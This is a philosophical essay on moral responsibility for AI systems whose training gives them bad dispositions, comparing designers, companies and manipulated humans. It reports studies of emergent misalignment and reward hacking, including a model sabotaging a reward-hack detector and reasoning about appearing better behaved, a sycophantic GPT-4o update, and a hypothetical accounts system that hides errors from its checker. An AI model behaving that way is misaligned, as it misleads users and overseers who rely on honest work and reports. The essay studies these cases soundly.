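Brainwashers bypassed Beth's control over her own mind, but a new robot has no such control to bypass. Mele had also considered a case like the robot's, in which a devil creates an agent with certain values already in place. He thought the agent would still be under a kind of compulsion if it could not shed them.

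Step 2 is plausible, but step 3 is doubtful for systems that learn. In reinforcement learning, a system makes many attempts at a task, a scoring rule called a reward function rates them, and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to high scores. Hakli and Mäkelä treat the reward function as one of the robot's own values. But makers often use it only during training, and the finished system may have learned to pursue something else. The makers of the accounts system rewarded it for books that looked correct to a checker, and it learned to hide errors because the checker missed hidden ones. Hakli and Mäkelä could answer that this habit is still rooted in the reward. It is, but Mara's dishonesty was also rooted in a fear of embarrassment that she never chose.

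### Why companies might be different

In *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* (*AI and Ethics*, 2023), Courtenage compares machines with companies. If a chemicals company poisons a river to save money, we blame the company, even though it has no feelings. It has goals, compares ways of reaching them and can recognise harm. An intelligent machine might do all of this as well, so it seems we should be able to blame it too.

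Courtenage thinks we should not hold a machine responsible for what it does, because it lacks control over how it chooses. He distinguishes between limiting what an agent can do and limiting what it can want. Suppose someone secretly ensures that Y can act only in ways that hurt Z. Y may still be responsible for hurting Z, since he may have wanted to do so anyway. But if the manipulator alters Y's mind so that he cannot even conceive of sparing Z, Y is not responsible. Courtenage compares designing a machine to the second kind of interference, because makers want to be sure the machine will serve their purpose and so settle the beliefs and desires from which it will choose.

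Founders design companies for a purpose too. But a company's directors have wills of their own, which its founding documents did not create, and they can rewrite those documents. Courtenage holds that only total manipulation excuses an agent, so a company has no such excuse. The people who use or repair a machine can change its design, but they are not parts of it in the way directors are parts of a company. A machine that rewrites its own code does so by standards that came from its original design. Building in some randomness would not help either, because the designers would have chosen that as well.

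This exception for companies depends on the freedom of the people in them. If directors may revise a charter by standards they got from their parents and teachers, it is unclear why a machine may not revise its code by standards it got from its makers. The word "total" is also a problem, because a language model, the kind of system behind most chatbots, gets many of its tendencies from text that millions of people wrote for other purposes. Its makers often cannot predict what it will do. Their design strongly influences its conduct but does not determine all of it.

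Courtenage accepts that an artificial agent might be responsible for its conduct if its design were weak enough. His example is a robot whose makers tell it only to make people happy by being happy itself, and leave it to learn how from the happy people it meets. He does not say how weak the design would have to be. Even if such a robot were responsible for the harm it did, its makers might be more to blame for giving it a vague goal than for giving it a precise one.

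### Whether a designed agent can be responsible

In *Designing responsible agents*, Gudmunsen (2025) argues that designed agents can be responsible under all the mainstream theories of responsibility. He can accept Hakli and Mäkelä's premise that other agents design an artificial agent's character, but he rejects their further premise that this puts it in the position of a manipulated human, without meaningful control of its actions. He draws on philosophers' replies to stories such as Mele's about Ernie. He thinks each reply allows for responsible artificial agents, though some would make them much harder to build than others.

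A philosopher who already holds that Ernie is responsible would presumably require only that the accounts system understand moral reasons and be able to act on them. Fischer and Ravizza would also require that it take responsibility, on the basis of evidence, for the way it reasons. Makers could give a system experiences from which it might learn that others can fairly blame it. But if they simply installed that belief, it would not rest on the right evidence.

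Gudmunsen had been less hopeful in his doctoral thesis, *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023). He argued that designed systems generally cannot be responsible because they are not autonomous, though some special kinds of design might avoid this problem. He thought the most promising route was to let artificial agents evolve, which would leave less for a designer to decide. Hakli and Mäkelä, however, say that the source of a compelled value does not have to be an agent, so on their view an evolved goal that the system could not shed would excuse it as much as a designed one.

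### Whether the same reasoning excuses people

But evolution also gave humans goals they cannot shed. Babies want comfort and company long before they can reason about either, and these wants guide much of what they learn. If a basic goal like this excuses a robot, it seems it should also excuse Mara.

Hakli and Mäkelä foresee the objection that genes and upbringing determine what people are like. They answer that the kind of determination matters and that engineering is the wrong kind. But they also allow that the source of an engineered value need not be an agent, and that the value need not replace an earlier one. These concessions seem to leave little to distinguish engineering from a human childhood.

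They might appeal to people's ability to change. They describe a soldier's son who adopts his father's values and becomes a mercenary, then sickens of killing and becomes a peace activist, and they ask whether we can even imagine this story about a robot. Perhaps no present robot could change as the son did, which would be a good reason not to blame present robots as we blame people. But a robot with every human capacity could go through such a crisis and shed at least some of the values its makers gave it, so the example does not support the claim that this robot would still lack responsibility.

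*Manipulation cases in free will and moral responsibility, part 2* describes another difference, suggested by Herdova. Ernie, unlike ordinary people, is the tool of whoever designed him, in his case a goddess, and being a tool may reduce or remove responsibility. Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, similarly argues that AI systems cannot be responsible because they depend on human goals built into their design. These views could excuse robots without excusing everybody, but they are most convincing when the makers wanted the bad behaviour. The accounts system is the firm's tool, but nobody wanted it to hide errors, and hiding them does not serve the firm.

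Altehenger and colleagues answer Hakli and Mäkelä differently. They compare Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit, with Tesber, a self-driving taxi whose only goal on the road is profit. Each finds a man lying in a narrow lane at night, works out that stopping would take time and that nobody will notice, and runs him over. We would call Travis ruthless without first asking how he became that way, and he would still be ruthless if evil neuroscientists had made him so. In the same way, they argue, Tesber's conduct can reflect badly on Tesber even though engineers chose its goal. They leave open whether it would be fair to sanction Travis or Tesber.

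Travis is ruthless because he does not care whether the man lives, and critics will say that a taxi cannot fail to care in this sense. Altehenger and colleagues reply that, on one leading theory, desiring something just is having a learning system that treats it as a reward. By that standard, a program that learns to please the players of a computer game already has desires. They acknowledge that readers who think this makes desires too easy to have may prefer to reject the theory. If Altehenger and colleagues are right, attributability does not depend on origin for machines any more than for people, and Hakli and Mäkelä's argument can at most limit accountability.

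### Where endowment ends for a trained system

To apply premise 2 to the accounts system, we need to know which parts of its history belong to its endowment and which to its own use of reason.

The architecture is the easiest part to classify. Makers choose how the system's calculations fit together and usually start its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, at random values. Before training, the system cannot perform any useful task, well or badly.

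Next, a language model learns to predict vast amounts of text. The text includes honest bookkeeping as well as excuses, frauds and stories about liars, and the model learns to continue all of them. This is more like an infant absorbing its surroundings than an adult deciding what to believe. The model did not choose the text and had no standards of its own for rejecting any of it, so what it learned is part of what it was given.

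Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because the system's own conduct now shapes it. The accounts system tried many ways of balancing the books, sometimes writing out its reasoning first, and the training algorithm strengthened the ways that scored well. If writing out reasons counts as reasoning, the system's tendency to hide errors came partly from its own use of reason. But the makers chose the tasks and the scoring rule, and the system could not stop a high score from changing it. Its position is like that of Mara's colleague whose father taught him to cheat, though the colleague could at least reconsider those lessons as an adult.

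The system often does not have the same chance after release, because many developers keep the weights fixed while people use it. Hiding an error on Monday does not make the accounts system more likely to hide one on Tuesday, unless it keeps a memory of what it did or its developers use Monday's records for further training. If a system has fixed weights and no memory, its conduct after release expresses its disposition but does not shape it. Such a system has nothing like the period in Mara's twenties when she could have broken the pattern, so we cannot trace its vice to a time when it should have stopped.

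We could still blame it for particular acts if it could see why it should report an error and could act on that reason. But premise 2 would be false of the disposition, or at best partly true, because the makers supplied nearly everything that produced it.

### When a narrow habit spreads

Makers sometimes supply a bad disposition unknowingly. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for coding help and received code with an undisclosed security flaw. When asked about other subjects, the model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice or tried to deceive the user. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight questions selected by the researchers, while the original model never did.

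The 20% figure exaggerates how often the model behaved badly in general, since the rate was about 6% on a larger set of questions that the researchers chose in advance. Many answers from a smaller, openly available model that they trained in the same way were also incoherent. Turner and colleagues (2025) overcame much of this incoherence in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, where they trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless extreme-sports tips. Some of these models gave bad answers up to 40% of the time, while 99% of their answers were coherent.

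As a control in the original study, Betley and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the same flawed code, but this time the user explained that he needed insecure code for a class on computer security. This copy showed almost none of the wider bad behaviour. That behaviour therefore came from examples in which the assistant gave flawed code to someone who had not asked for it, not from the code alone.

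MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), mostly at the AI company Anthropic, found something similar in conditions closer to ordinary training. Their paper, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, is about reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task. For example, a model can make a program stop and report success before the tests run. The researchers gave a model documents describing such tricks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where they knew the tricks would work.

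After the model had learned to cheat, it also did worse things that nobody had rewarded. When researchers asked it to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. When they asked about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear better behaved than it was. Standard safety training made it behave well in ordinary conversation, but much of the bad behaviour remained when it worked on longer tasks by itself.

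The researchers then changed the training instructions to say that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its wider bad behaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The study shows that makers can produce a broadly bad disposition by rewarding one kind of cheating. It does not show how often this happens by accident, because the researchers had taught the model ways to cheat and picked tasks that allowed them.

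### How far this resembles habituation

Aristotle thought that people become unjust by doing unjust things, and the Anthropic model became worse by cheating. The effect of permission also fits his view well. A student who opens locks in a locksmith's class makes the same movements as a burglar, but she is not practising burglary, because what an agent practises depends on what it thinks it is doing. The instructions seem to have changed something comparable in the model.

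The likeness is weaker in Betley's experiment, because the researchers supplied the flawed code and adjusted the model's weights to make it more likely to produce it. The model did not write the code itself and then learn from its success. The code in the training data was therefore not the model's own act, just as a boy does not steal if his father moves his hand into a shopkeeper's till.

The change is also faster and broader than habituation. Mara's lies made her a liar over many years, but they did not make her want to enslave anyone. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI offer an explanation. They found that the further training strengthened patterns of activity inside the model that were already associated with morally dubious characters in the text it had learned from. If this explanation is right, the training brought out a bad character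 that was already available more than it built one up from single acts, so more of the vice was in the endowment.

Wang and colleagues also found that training on a few hundred harmless examples could undo most of the damage. Aristotle's unjust man, by contrast, may be beyond reform. But the model did not reform itself, since people chose the examples and ran the training, as they had the first time.

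The biggest difference concerns knowledge. Aristotle blames people for their characters because they know that acts form dispositions and can stop in time. A model might be able to state that reward hacking spreads, since people have written about it, but it would still need a way to act on that knowledge during training, by refusing a task or reporting a faulty test without losing score. Its makers could provide this. Until they do, they are much closer than the model to Aristotle's person who knowingly does what will produce a vice.

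### What developers say

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing the character it hopes Claude, its family of models, will have. The company admits that training is imperfect and that parts of Claude's character may not fit the description. It wants Claude to own its mistakes and learn from them, as a mature adult would, but without excessive anxiety.

Anthropic does not use this to shift blame to the model. In the same document, it takes full responsibility for its own actions, even though competition and commercial pressure keep it from developing Claude as an ideal actor would. It also says that traits it leaves to the training data, instead of shaping deliberately, are not automatically truer to Claude or more up to Claude. Leaving them alone is also a choice for which it says it is responsible, so it does not accept lack of intent as an excuse for a flaw.

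Anthropic points out that everyone's character comes from somewhere. It still hopes that Claude's choices can be its own, and that its actions and attitudes can express who Claude is in a coherent, rational way that Claude endorses. This is close to Frankfurt's view that identifying with one's motives is enough for responsibility. But training can also produce the endorsement. Anthropic concedes this and says it does not treat Claude's agreement with the constitution as strong evidence that the constitution is right.

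In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and agree with them too readily, then withdrew it within days. In a report that May, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Some testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because other tests looked good and users seemed to like it.

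Companies have reasons to accept blame in general terms, since it makes them look conscientious and may do them little harm. OpenAI's report is better evidence of where a flaw came from because it identifies decisions that the company could have made differently. Neither company defends itself by arguing that what it gave its model was good and the model misused it.

### Why blaming the system does not clear its maker

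The public might accept that defence more readily than the companies would. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), a study of how people see the minds of AI systems, participants attributed as much moral agency to a self-driving Tesla as to a chimpanzee. The researchers warn that if such a system caused harm, people might blame it and overlook the creators or operators who were responsible.

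Waltermann, of Maastricht University, rejects the related argument that we should never hold AI systems legally responsible because other people could then hide behind them. There is a real risk that people will blame the wrong party, but blame is not a fixed quantity, so blaming the system need not reduce the blame on its makers.

Makers may still say they could not have known what a learning system would do. Hakli and Mäkelä describe the worry that when such a system causes harm, nobody has enough knowledge or control to be responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, replies that designers and users know they cannot predict the system and choose to use it anyway. This is harmless with a chess program, but it is reckless to send an armed robot into battle without knowing how it will carry out its task. Their ignorance of the exact outcome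 is then part of what they are to blame for.

Altehenger and colleagues' case against Tesber also counts against its makers. They say that Tesber's lack of any desire to avoid killing explains what it did, because it could easily have had that desire. A toddler who does harm is different, since he could not yet have had such a desire. But Tesber could easily have had it because a programmer could have put it there, and the easier that would have been, the less excuse the programmer has. Disapproving of Tesber also does nothing for the dead man's family, and Altehenger and colleagues themselves say that their view does not remove the need for strong incentives to make AI safe, or for schemes to compensate people it harms.

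The makers of the accounts system are in much the same position. They rewarded books that looked correct, and since 2025 they could have read that rewarding one kind of cheating can produce others. They could have planted errors and checked whether the system reported them. If they did not, they are to blame for its dishonesty, whether or not the system is also to blame. Mara's old firm only bought the system and had no way to look inside it, so it has a better excuse, at least until someone finds that a payment reported as lost by the bank was never lost.
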